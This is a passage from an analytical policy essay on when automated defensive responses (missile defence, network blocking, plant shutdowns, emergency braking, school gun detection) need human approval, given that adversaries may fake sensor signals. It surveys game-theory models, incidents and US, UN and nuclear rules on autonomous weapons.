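With no approver, the defender in this game could only switch unpredictably between acting and holding fire, and would lose 0.91*F* per alarm. This approver reduces that loss by only 7%. An approver who was never fooled but still let half of the real threats through would reduce it to 0.83*F*. One who was fooled as often as this one but let through only a tenth of the real threats would reduce it to 0.53*F*. With these stakes, giving approvers more time would reduce losses much more than making them more suspicious.

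In the game, a real attack costs the attacker no more than a fake one. But a missile costs far more than a foam decoy, and this changes the defender's best policy. If a real attack costs the attacker an extra *F*, the defender should refer about 34% of alarms to a person.

Attackers should not be able to predict which alarms will be checked further, though no one would leave the response to an incoming missile to chance. Research on computer and control systems supports making these checks unpredictable. In *Simulation of Attacker Defender Interaction in a Noisy Security Game* (2022), responding to a false alarm is penalised so heavily that the defender waits for many alerts before acting. An attacker who knows how many keeps attacking until just before the defender would respond. *Game theoretical modelling of network/cybersecurity* (2019) gives the example of a defender who investigates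 only alerts about high-value targets, which leaves an attacker free to go after moderately valuable ones. To make the defence less predictable, *A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* (2021) has the defender pick the alarm threshold at random from time to time.

A more hopeful result from arms control probably doesn't apply here. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) considers an inspector who has fewer inspections than periods to inspect. If the inspector commits to a suitable random schedule, the other side obeys the rules for as long as any inspections remain. The schedule deters violations because an inspector who catches one ends the game and can impose a penalty, but someone caught sending a fake radar track may lose nothing and can send another. A spoofer also wants to cause false alarms, whereas both sides of an inspection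 want to avoid them, as *Inspector Leadership*, a chapter on the same theory, points out.

Hespanha's *Application and Value of Deception* bears on how far a defender should trust a sensor that the adversary can influence, though its game reverses the roles. An attacker chooses between two targets, and a defender with three units to protect them can let the attacker see one. If the defender controls everything the attacker sees, the attacker can do no better than ignore it and choose at random. The attacker should follow the sensor if it is more likely to spot two hidden units than one on open display. Below that level of reliability, the sensor can become worthless even though it still detects some things the defender meant to hide. By the same logic, a missile crew whose only evidence comes from a fully compromised radar should act as if there had been no alarm. This weakens the case for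 automatic response and the case for human approval based on the same display equally.

Attackers rarely have full control of a sensor, and faking a signal usually takes resources. *Feints* (Hendricks and McAfee, 2006) models an attacker who divides limited resources between the real attack and a diversion. If the defender ignored the signal, the attacker would have little reason to divert resources from the real attack, and the signal would then be worth following. The signal therefore keeps some value. The paper's main historical case is the Allied deception before D-Day. The Allies dropped two bombs on Calais for every one on Normandy, and 19 German divisions stayed at Calais after the landings.

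In this model, a defender with a poor sensor faces constant small feints, while one with a good sensor faces occasional feints that take up more than half of the attacker's resources. Past a certain point, making the sensor more revealing helps the attacker, because it makes feinting easier. Improving the one sensor that everybody already trusts could therefore make deception more worthwhile. A separate source would have less of this drawback if the attacker had to spend resources to deceive it too.

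Attackers may also target the referral step. The software that decides which cases a person sees uses the same input as the classifier, so a small change to that input might send a case to the wrong reviewer or to none. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (2025) claims to be the first study of this weakness. Its experiments used image-recognition tasks and simulated experts, so more research is needed before the findings can be applied to weapons.

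### Which numbers are in dispute

Most of the disagreement between the three views concerns *d* and *m*, and tests could narrow it.

| Quantity | What people dispute | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Advocates of approval stress that an adversary can lower it at will | Alarm records, but only for accidental false alarms |
| *d* | Supporters of limits set in advance think it is high in salvos and when links fail; others reply that better sensors and more staff would lower it | Timed exercises with full crews, mass raids and broken links |
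| *m* | Advocates of approval think a person would refuse many fakes; sceptics think an approver with the same display would accept most of them | Fakes from a separate team, mixed into ordinary watches without warning |
| *L* and *F* | How to weigh a lost ship against an airliner, and whether a death that nobody decided on is worse | Damage and interceptor costs only; the rest is a judgement |

Testers have to measure *d* and *m* on the same crew in the same exercise, because a crew that refused everything would have a perfect *m*. They also need to repeat the exercise at several alarm rates. In the flooding example, the adversary sent 100 fakes in both cases, but the best choice changed from referring to holding fire because the second crew could not keep up.

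## Automatic responses in networks, industrial plants and public places

The model of waiting costs gave every false response the same cost, *F*. For a missile that is reasonable, but someone can unblock a network connection within minutes, and a factory may be safest when it is standing still. It helps to divide the cost into two parts:

*F* = *cT* + *k*

Here *c* is the harm per hour while the response is in force, *T* is the time until somebody reverses it, and *k* is the harm that remains afterwards. The remaining harm is enormous when a missile hits an airliner, but usually almost zero when a connection is blocked, so the total harm from a wrongly blocked connection depends mainly on how soon someone notices the mistake.

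### Blocking traffic on a network

An intrusion prevention system inspects the packets passing through a network and compares them with known attacks or with normal behaviour. When it classifies traffic as hostile, it can drop a single packet, reset the connection, or block everything from the sender's address for a while. Dropping one packet does little harm, but blocking an address can cut off a whole campus, because many users often share a single address.

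An adversary can get a network to block an address by sending a forged packet, because the sender fills in the source address and networks don't always check it. The Network Working Group, which published many of the internet's technical standards, warned that an attack could appear to come from an innocent organisation. An administrator who filtered out that organisation's traffic would shut out legitimate users on the attacker's behalf. Automation makes this easier. Vulners, a database of software flaws, lists two BlackICE security products that, when customers switched on automatic blocking, let an outsider use forged packets to choose which addresses were blocked.

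Wrongful blocks can also be reduced without requiring a person's approval. Network Computing's *NIP Attacks in the Bud* advises administrators never to block an address because of traffic outside an established connection. To open a connection, a sender normally has to receive a reply and answer it, and someone using a forged address usually never sees the reply. A completed exchange takes a fraction of a second and is fairly good evidence that the address is genuine. The guide also recommends blocking only the offending packet or stream where possible, and keeping address blocks short because an innocent user may have the address next.

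Short blocks reduce *T*, but an adversary can still trigger more of them. A one-minute block on an address that 2,000 people share deprives them of about 33 hours of access in total. If the adversary triggers a new block every minute, those people have no access at all, even though the defender could have reversed each block.

### Striking back

A defender might also want to disable the machine that seems to be attacking. Suppose an action brings a benefit *B* if the threat classification is right and costs *F* if it is wrong. With *p* as the chance that it is right, the action is worth taking when

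*pB* > (1 − *p*)*F*, or *p* > *F* ÷ (*B* + *F*)

If a correct block prevents 9 units of harm and a mistaken one causes 1, the defender needs to be only 10% sure before blocking. If a block has already stopped most of the attack, a correct counterattack may prevent only 1 more unit of harm, while a mistaken one might cause 99, so the defender would need to be 99% sure before counterattacking. These numbers are invented, but the gap between the two thresholds would be large with any plausible figures.

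Blocking an address and striking back also require different evidence. A defender can block an address knowing only that harmful traffic is coming from it, but has to know who is responsible before striking back. Attackers often work through computers they have broken into, so even a genuine address may belong to a victim, such as a hospital. Forged addresses make the attacker harder still to identify. Microsoft pointed out in guidance for administrators that someone flooding a target needs no replies and so has good reason to forge the source address, which forces investigators to trace the packets back from network to network.

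A completed connection is therefore enough evidence to justify a block, but far too little to justify retaliation. Retaliation also damages somebody else's system, where the defender can't undo the harm, and a third party could forge evidence to set two organisations or states against each other. There is a strong case for requiring a person to authorise retaliation. Waiting for that decision does little harm, because a block can usually hold off the attack while people investigate.

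### The case for machine speed

A 2026 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief argues that in some network defence, human review now ensures defeat. Its main evidence is the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker of the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first observed attack using it. That time fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a week and then a day in 2026. The tracker projected an hour for later in 2026 and a minute by 2028. The piece also cites a 2025 essay by Bruce Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron warning that AI systems may soon find flaws and launch attacks faster than any human defender can respond.

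The piece makes a limited argument. It accepts that a person should go on deciding in routine work, and it calls networks the easier case because the failure is "a compromised network rather than a destroyed building". The tracker's figures mainly support repairing known flaws quickly. Spoofing hardly matters for such repairs, since a published flaw exists whether or not anyone is attacking. How fast an intruder spreads once inside would be more relevant to blocking live traffic, but the tracker does not measure it.

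Fast repairs can also cause harm. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company withdrew it within 80 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand.

Huang, Robin and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an Intent-Based and Ontology-Driven Autonomic Security Response*, give a different reason for automation: analysts face so many false alarms that they respond late or not at all. They want software to choose its own steps towards a desired state of the network, such as one in which an infected server can't contact the attacker. They call such a system "autonomic", meaning that it adapts under limited human oversight, and reserve "autonomous" for systems with no human intervention.

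The goal set for automated software must also include a limit that specifies what has to keep running. Software programmed only to isolate infected machines might isolate half the company's machines if a spoofed signal made them look infected. In *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems*, Hammar (2024) uses mathematics to search for strategies that stop attacks quickly while maintaining services, then tests them on an emulated copy of the network.

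### Which alerts go to a person

Commercial products often let the customer choose whether a response needs human approval. Check Point's *Block attackers upon IPS detection of popular attacks* describes a setting that blocks an attacker's address either automatically or after an administrator approves. The customer also sets how long the block lasts. A block, even a mistaken one, applies across the whole organisation.

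A more elaborate design comes from Huynh, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem*, who built it for schools and universities. Fixed rules sort the alerts into three levels:

- **High risk:** the system may contain the threat at once if the current policy and safety checks allow it.
- **Medium risk:** an administrator has to approve the action first.
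- **Low risk:** the system only watches the address, but repeated activity can raise the level.

The system checks a list of protected addresses twice, the second time immediately before it acts. Its blocks can expire automatically, and administrators can roll them back. A language model writes advice for the administrator but can't change the risk level or carry out a block.

All 96 functional tests gave the expected result, but they used simulated alerts on one computer, and Huynh and colleagues did not measure how often the system would block someone innocent. Producing advice for the administrator was the slow part. When eight medium-risk alerts arrived together, processing them took just over five minutes, and one waited almost two minutes before the language model started on it. In a separate comparison, the fixed rules and stored guidance met all the automatic scoring criteria in all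 30 cases, while the version with the language model met them in 18.

The larger problem with faked signals is that the alerts rated most severe get the least human attention. The rules base severity on factors such as the type of alert and the frequency of the activity. An adversary who imitates a severe attack may therefore trigger an immediate block, while a milder imitation waits for a person. Severity indicates how much damage a real attack would do (*L* in the earlier model). It is a poor guide to whether the attack is real or how many innocent people a block would cut off, which are better reasons for involving a person.

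### Plants that stop without asking

Chemical plants and refineries usually have a safety shutdown system separate from the equipment that controls normal production. When a sensor detects dangerously high pressure, for example, a controller closes a valve or cuts off the fuel. Electricity or compressed air often holds such a valve open, and a spring closes it if the supply fails, so a broken cable also stops the process.

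Nobody has to approve the shutdown, partly because a runaway reaction can develop faster than an operator already facing a screen full of alarms can respond. Another reason is that the operator knows what a stoppage costs and may be tempted to wait for one more reading. Plants tend instead to require a person to reset the system before production restarts, when there is time to examine the sensors and look for deception.

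To avoid needless shutdowns, many plants install three sensors and act only when two agree. In the earlier two-sensor example, each rule let either fakes or hidden threats succeed 19% of the time. With two out of three independent sensors, and the same 10% chance of deceiving each, both rates are

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

They return to 10% if the three sensors completely share a weakness, which is a real possibility when a plant buys three of the same model.

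A needless shutdown does harm beyond lost production. Sudden cooling strains equipment, operators may have to burn off gas, and restarting is dangerous. The explosion that killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005 happened while workers were restarting a unit after maintenance. Even a stoppage that looks fully reversible can therefore have a substantial *k*.

Stopping a plant does not always make it safe. At Fukushima in 2011, three reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck, but their fuel kept producing heat, and the cores melted after the tsunami cut the power for cooling. A stop that is safe for one plant may also be harmful when many plants stop together. On 28 April 2025, generators in Spain disconnected automatically as the voltage on the grid rose. This protected their equipment but drove the voltage higher, and Spain and Portugal lost power.

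A false shutdown may be less dangerous than a disabled safety system. In the best-known attack on such a system, in 2017, hackers planted malware, later named Triton, in the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant. The controllers detected a fault and stopped the plant, which led investigators to the intrusion. The hackers probably wanted to be able to disable the protection. Requiring a person to approve each shutdown would not have helped against that, because disabled controllers would not have sent any requests for approval.

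### False braking

Automatic emergency braking also treats stopping as the safe choice, although it may not be on a busy road. In 2022 the American road safety regulator opened an investigation into about 416,000 Teslas after 354 complaints of unexpected braking. At 30 metres per second, a driver following one second behind has a gap of 30 metres. If that driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, their car travels 45 metres before it starts to slow, so it hits the car in front if both brake equally hard to a standstill. The braking happens too quickly for anyone in either car to approve or cancel it.

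The vehicle defence that Wasif and colleagues proposed in 2026 tries to avoid an all-or-nothing response. The car carries out

action = (1 − α) × its own plan + α × a safer action

where α rises with the risk score. If the car plans no braking and the safer action is full braking, an α of 0.5 produces half braking. Other safer actions include capping the speed or limiting the steering. The software smooths the score and restricts how fast α can change, which should prevent one odd reading from causing a jolt.

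Grading makes each false response milder, but the score partly helps the attacker. In the tests, a phantom obstacle four metres ahead passed as plausible under the collision warning sign, which raises the score. Abnormal lidar data raise the same score, even though they are a reason to doubt that the obstacle exists. Suspicion that the obstacle is fake can therefore lead to more braking.

The software also learns which correction to use by scoring each one on whether a human takes over shortly afterwards, with a small deduction for large corrections. Needless braking that a passenger tolerates would therefore count largely as a success. A better design would distinguish a nearby object from a possibly false sensor reading, and respond to the latter by slowing gently while another sensor checks.

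### False terrain warnings in the cockpit

An airliner's terrain warning system normally leaves the response to the pilots, but they are expected to obey its warnings almost automatically. Part of the system compares the aircraft's satellite position with a stored map of the ground. If interference makes the aircraft appear to be among mountains, the system may issue a "pull up" warning while the aircraft is cruising safely. Some receivers don't recover properly, so false warnings can also occur long after the aircraft has left the affected area.

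At 11,000 metres the crew can dismiss the warning with some confidence, because no mountain is that high and the ordinary altimeter measures air pressure, which a false satellite signal does not change. Near the ground, in cloud or at night, they may have only seconds to react and no such way to check the warning. The standard procedure is then to climb at once. In daylight, pilots may treat the warning as a caution if they can clearly see that there is no danger.

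The formula for striking back gives the same answer. If hitting a mountain is 10,000 times worse than an unnecessary climb, climbing makes sense even if the warning has only about a one in 10,000 chance of being true. An unnecessary climb can still injure someone in the cabin or bring the aircraft close to another, and crews who have had many false warnings may hesitate when one is true.

Regulators concentrate on preparing crews for this. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency advises airlines to brief pilots on affected areas and have them check their position against ground-based navigation aids. It also advises airlines to make sure the destination has an approach that doesn't need satellite navigation, and pilots to report interference to air traffic control. The US Federal Aviation Administration gives similar advice. These precautions give the crew independent evidence before a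 warning sounds, while they still have time to use it.

### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

Responses are harder in public security, because an alert may send armed people towards a stranger. On 20 October 2025 Taki Allen, a 16-year-old pupil at Kenwood High School in Maryland, was outside with friends after football practice when Omnilert, a program that searches school camera images for guns, flagged him as possibly armed. He had been eating Doritos, and the program had misread the images without anyone trying to deceive it.

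The official timeline is in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025):

- **7:04 p.m.** Omnilert issued the alert.
- **7:05 to 7:06 p.m.** Two school safety officials and a police facilitator reviewed the alert and cancelled it.
- **7:17 p.m.** The principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after hours.
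- **7:23 p.m.** The first officer arrived, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

Allen told The Banner that police pointed guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him. The police detained all four teenagers in the group, according to CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag*.

People had checked the picture twice before the principal's call. Omnilert's staff looked first and passed it on because the object in it closely resembled a gun. The school system's reviewers then caught the mistake within two minutes. The superintendent reasonably said, according to CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*, that the program had done its job of alerting people who would check the picture.

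But school administrators could still call the police themselves after the cancellation, although they were supposed to receive alerts for information only. Fifteen people had received this alert, five from the schools and ten from the police, according to The Banner's account of a report by the state's inspector general for education. The principal opened it from a text message, watched the video and enlarged the image. She noticed the cancellation only after police had cleared the grounds. The inspector general found that zooming in on a phone could cause someone to overlook the cancellation message.

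The four students sued in November 2026. They allege that the principal overrode the cancellation, and that the responding officers had the picture but did not look at it before drawing their guns, according to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips*. Omnilert responded that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". No court has ruled on the allegations.

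False alarms from this system were routine. The inspector general found that fewer than 1% of the thousands of alerts since 2023 had required a call to the police. WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response* reports that the lawsuit describes the other 99% as false positives. That may overstate the error rate, because an alert for a toy gun can be a correct detection and still not require police. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*, the complaint also says that the alert carried a 90% confidence rating. If so, nobody should have taken that rating to mean a 90% chance of a gun.

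Omnilert defends its program's sensitivity by arguing that missing a real gun is the worst outcome. The program still failed to detect a hidden gun before a fatal shooting at Antioch High School in Tennessee in January 2025.

The inspector general recommended that the schools review how many people receive alerts, and that staff use Omnilert's app so that everyone sees alerts in the same format. Charles County, also in Maryland, sends its alerts only to its security team. Its safety director says the county has had no false positives, though Baltimore County has far more pupils.

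Having fewer recipients would also help against deliberate attempts to cause such a scene. Someone could bring armed police to a school by showing a camera a convincing imitation gun, and each additional recipient would be another person who might call the police.

### How far reversibility can replace approval

Reversibility is a good reason to let a system act before a person approves the response, if the lasting harm is small and somebody will notice a mistake quickly. Temporary blocks on single connections meet both conditions. A mistaken block on a shared address may not be noticed quickly, especially if the people it cuts off need the same network to reach the help desk.

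An adversary can also repeat the trick. If they trigger *n* false responses, the total cost is

*n*(*cT* + *k*)

and they choose *n*. A system that may block freely because each block is harmless needs a limit on the total, with a person deciding what happens after that. Even a small *k* matters in this sum. A plant that can safely survive one false shutdown a year may not survive one a week.

Whether a response can be undone is also a separate question from whether it is justified. Plants accept shutdowns that are expensive to reverse because the alternative may be an explosion, and pilots obey terrain warnings for a similar reason. In both cases, the size of *L* justifies the response. A counterattack or a police search can hardly be reversed, and waiting for better evidence often does less harm in those cases.

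Many responses can be reversed only until a certain moment, and a person's decision is most useful shortly before then. At Kenwood High School, that moment came when the officers drew their guns. For the six minutes after the principal's call, anyone who knew of the cancellation could have stopped the officers by radio.

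## What current laws and policies require

No single law covers all of these responses. Missile batteries, nuclear command posts and face-recognition cameras come under different rules, some of which are internal policies that the officials who follow them can rewrite. Most of the rules call for some form of human judgement or oversight, but very few require a person to approve each response.

### The Pentagon's three categories of weapon

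The United States has the most detailed public rules on weapons. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) applies to the whole department, including the engineers who design weapons and the commanders who use them. It is a policy rather than a statute, so the department can change it without congressional approval. Its central requirement is that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

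The directive does not define "appropriate". Just Security cites a 2016 US statement to the United Nations that the wording is deliberately vague because the right level of judgement changes with the environment. In practice, someone has to weigh what the weapon does, how much time there is, where it operates and how it might fail.

The directive sorts weapons by what they do after someone switches them on:

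- A **semi-autonomous** weapon is intended to engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. It may find, track and rank targets by itself, and time the shot.
- An **autonomous** weapon can select and engage targets without further action by an operator.
- An **operator-supervised** autonomous weapon does the same, but its operator can step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

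The semi-autonomous category is looser than requiring a human in the loop for every target, because an operator can select a whole group at once, such as a particular formation of tanks. Just Security has raised the concern that the Pentagon has not made clear how tightly an operator must define the group. The directive partly settles this, because a general class of targets, or a particular model of tank, does not count as a specific group. A harder case is a drone swarm sent to attack a formation that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. If the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, it is unclear whether the drones may find and attack them individually. Any decoys the enemy deployed in those 20 minutes would also look like members of the group.

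The definition also depends on intention. A homing missile counts as semi-autonomous if its users rely on tactics that make it likely that only the chosen targets are in view when its seeker switches on. Such tactics offer little protection when the chosen target is false. On 2 April 2003 the Patriot crews were reacting to a ballistic missile that did not exist, and the interceptor's seeker found a Navy jet.

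### Senior review and its exemptions

A Pentagon directive requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three to approve it again before the forces field it. Before development, they must verify, among other things, that the test plans include possible enemy actions, and before fielding, that programmers can correct unintended behaviour quickly. A modified weapon needs a new review if the countermeasures expected from the enemy differ substantially from those the earlier review covered. This is a good rule against deception, but it applies only when the weapon is modified. If only the enemy's methods change, the directive relies on monitoring to detect the change.

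Four groups of weapons do not need the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, by engaging equipment in sudden or mass attacks;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again by engaging equipment;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as electronic jamming.

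The 2023 revision added the exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. Michael Horowitz, who then headed the Pentagon office responsible, called the revision "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense (2023). But the analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that subtle additions like this one had made it easier to develop an armed robot dog.

The exemption for bases and crewed ships matters most here because it covers the weapons that respond fastest to sensor data. An adversary would therefore most want to trigger these weapons with false data. Horowitz (2025) defends the exemption in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, arguing that such weapons have existed for decades and that ordinary reviews already make them safe enough. The Patriot's record in 2003 is a reason to be less confident. Still, exempt weapons skip only the extra review and must meet the requirements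 for testing and human judgement.

The restriction to equipment protects people less than it seems to. In military usage, a crewed aircraft counts as equipment. The system also applies the restriction based on its own classification of the target, and the Patriot software had classified the Tornado as a missile.

The directive does not apply to cyberspace capabilities, so a military program that blocks network traffic, or strikes back at the apparent attacker, comes under other and largely secret rules. It also excludes mines, which would probably include a modern version of CAPTOR, and systems that are not weapons. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the distinction between weapons and other systems is out of date, and that software which combines sensor feeds and chooses targets should itself count as a weapon system. CSIS wants the definition to cover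 the entire chain from sensor to strike. That change would matter for deception, because a false signal misleads that software before any missile is launched.

### What the directive requires about deception

The directive explicitly covers deceived sensors. Its definition of "failure" includes the effects of jamming, spoofing and decoys, and it requires weapons that use AI to be resilient against spoofing. Tests must give enough confidence that a weapon works "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". This requirement comes close to a test in which attackers learn from each attempt, which would settle how well machines detect deception.

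However, the directive sets no specific limit on unintended engagements. Developers must reduce them to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", so they cannot minimise risk by building a weapon that never fires. This is reasonable, since such a weapon would miss every threat. But it leaves testers and officials to decide how to balance false responses against missed threats, and the public seldom sees their results. The policy therefore relies heavily on testers, and Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the Pentagon's 2027 budget request would cut funding for its operational testing office by two-thirds.

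A weapon must also complete its engagements within the period, area and other limits that its commander intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator. This requirement works well when a munition has strayed or searched for too long. It does little against a fake target that appears in the right area at the right time, because no limit has been broken. A munition that navigates by a spoofed satellite signal may also register a position inside the area when it is actually outside.

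Displays must let trained operators readily see which actions they have to perform and which the system will perform by itself. In 2003, an officer ordered Patriot launchers to "ready" without realising that one would fire. A display that met this standard might have prevented that order.

The directive does not require independent corroboration of what a sensor detects, so a weapon is allowed to fire on the evidence of a single sensor if its testers are satisfied with that sensor.

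### Whether a human must be in the loop

Horowitz, whose former office wrote the Pentagon's current directive, says it does not require a human in the loop, although American officials often claim that it does. The phrase appears nowhere in the directive, and he says the drafters left it out intentionally. In his account, the directive requires an informed human decision before the use of force, and that decision can come well before the weapon fires.

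Horowitz gives the example of the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that protects ships. A person normally controls it directly, but an operator may switch it to automatic when there are more incoming threats than a person can track. Horowitz sees human judgement in both the commander's decision to authorise the gun's use and the operator's choice of mode. He reasons the same way about a future missile that picks out its own target after launch, and about uncrewed aircraft with orders to attack enemy bombers. An autonomous tank would be harder to justify because it would meet a greater variety of situations.

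An unnamed Pentagon official contradicted Horowitz, telling NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The directive's text clearly supports Horowitz, since it defines autonomous weapons as ones that need no further intervention and then explains how to get them approved. The official may have been describing current practice or referring to the decision to send the weapon out. Horowitz thinks people often confuse that decision with intervention afterwards, and would rather drop the phrase "in the loop".

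Horowitz's reading is awkward if an adversary is faking signals, because a commander can exercise excellent judgement about a weapon that meets a false target the next day. Horowitz would answer that testing has to show beforehand that the weapon can cope, and that the commander remains accountable. As he also points out, pilots already fire missiles that they can't call back. But a pilot has usually seen some evidence about the particular target, while an officer who switches on an automatic defence hasn't yet seen any about the next target.

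Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic object to the policy itself. In 2013 they criticised the first version as a temporary measure that officials could waive. The current version still lets the deputy secretary of defense waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. More broadly, they argue that an internal policy is no substitute for a legal ban on weapons that choose their own targets. They agree with Horowitz, who stresses that the directive prohibits no type of autonomous weapon, but this is what they dislike about it.

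### What changed in 2026

On 5 June 2026, in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. No new version appears to have been published by the 3 September deadline or since, so the 2023 text remains current.

In April the Pentagon quietly revised its doctrine on choosing targets, which now anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story, quotes its warning that the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". This would be a move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop, and perhaps further. But the passage comes from a chapter about the future and authorises no particular weapon. The Pentagon responded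 that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

Under a memorandum on defences against drones, officials must treat delay in approving such equipment as an operational risk. If an approving authority has not acted within 30 days, the matter goes to the defense secretary's office. The rules for using the equipment stay the same, according to the St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, which reprints the official announcement. The memorandum therefore does not allow operators to fire sooner, but they may receive systems that have had less scrutiny. On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also created Project Agincourt to prepare a military command for autonomous warfare. One of its tasks is to try out a way of buying weapons that emphasises rapid testing and fielding, according to the National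 Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

Earlier in the year, the AI company Anthropic had refused Pentagon contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth wanted suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, which can include such weapons because American law does not prohibit them. Anthropic's terms had been stricter than the law. The Pentagon responded to the refusal with what Liang calls unprecedented coercive actions.

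A week after the President's order, Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, wrote to Hegseth to warn of the risks that a rapid update could pose to American troops and allies (Gallego, 2026). One of his questions was whether the Pentagon had assessed efforts by adversaries to deliberately cause autonomous weapons incidents in order to undermine American basing and overflight rights (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). An adversary could do this by tricking an American battery into hitting something that belonged to the host country.

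### The defence authorisation bill

Congress could turn much of the directive into law through the annual defence authorisation bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a version in June 2026 that would make the senior review a legal requirement. According to Liang, this version would also require weapons to allow human supervision, include ways to intervene or stop, have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and keep records of how they selected targets. These requirements do not appear to include a minimum decision time like the one ARI proposes.

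The committee also wants a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This may be one of its more useful ideas, because the near misses would show how often crews catch false tracks.

S. 4682, a separate bill before the U.S. Congress, addresses deception more explicitly. It would require, as far as practicable, fail-safes that enable manual control when autonomous systems are "degraded, jammed, spoofed". Manual control is a sensible remedy for jamming but a weak one for convincing spoofing, because the crew would still see false data unless it had another source of information.

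The House version asks the Pentagon to consider many of the same issues when it revises the directive, but gives it more freedom. The House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, eight days after the Senate failed to open debate on its own version. On 17 November, Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reported that committee staff were negotiating a compromise and both bills would expire if Congress did not finish by 3 January 2027. Senator Tim Kaine expects the bill to be settled together with defence spending, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*.

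Even if the bills do not pass, the Senate's provisions may come back. They largely follow a proposal by Jack Reed and Chris Coons, both Democrats, whose party won both chambers in November's elections. Reed is in line to chair the committee that will write the next bill.

### Nuclear weapons: the launch and the warning

Governments agree more readily on human control of nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. Neither country can enforce this political commitment, and Russia has not publicly made a comparable one.

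A month later Congress adopted a statement of policy, in the defence authorisation act for 2025, that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that a person must act to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The Senate committee's 2026 text would go further and prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Liang notes that the committee did not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting as well.

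These commitments cover the decision to launch, but the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 occurred in the warning systems. A government could keep every commitment and still let software detect the missiles, classify them and calculate how many minutes remain. The President would still make the decision, but would base it on the software's output. Perimeter, as most accounts describe it, would also comply, because duty officers in a bunker make the final choice.

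American policy under Biden was broader. In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, quoted by Horowitz, the administration promised to keep a person involved in every step "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. "Informing" extends the promise to the warning system. Rules that accompanied an October 2024 memorandum, known as NSM-25, likewise barred agencies from using AI to remove that person. But Trump's June order rescinds NSM-25, according to a law firm's note on Mondaq, so it is unclear whether those rules still apply.

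In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control. It calls for human control and oversight of command systems that include AI, not only of the decision to launch. The resolution is not binding, and the United States and Russia voted against it.

The value of a promise to keep a person in the warning chain would depend on the evidence available to that person. Petrov could look at the satellite's picture as well as the computer's assessment, but an officer whose job was only to confirm that assessment and pass it on would also satisfy the promise.

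### Talks at the United Nations

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for over a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular arms such as blinding lasers. In 2023, a UN policy paper, the New Agenda for Peace, called for a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2026. According to Just Security, the lack of progress is partly because governments cannot agree on what such a weapon is.

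A group of government experts has nevertheless produced a draft, and versions from 2025 call for human judgement and control suited to the context. They list limits on targets, duration, area and scale as ways to achieve this. This approach is much closer to setting limits in advance, the second of the three views in this debate, than to requiring approval of each strike. The draft still lacked the two provisions that the ICRC wants added.

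The experts' work was due to go to the convention's review conference in November 2026. The convention operates by consensus, so a single government can block a new protocol. Earlier protocols took effect six months after 20 states had accepted them, so one adopted at the conference could not bind any state before 2027. The UN General Assembly, which decides by majority, has passed resolutions on autonomous weapons by wide margins every year since 2023. The United States voted against the 2025 resolution after supporting the earlier ones.

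In the meantime, the general law of war applies. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. What is feasible depends on the time and information sources they have, so a crew with one radar and one minute to decide is required to do less checking than a headquarters with several sensors and an hour.

### The European Union's AI Act

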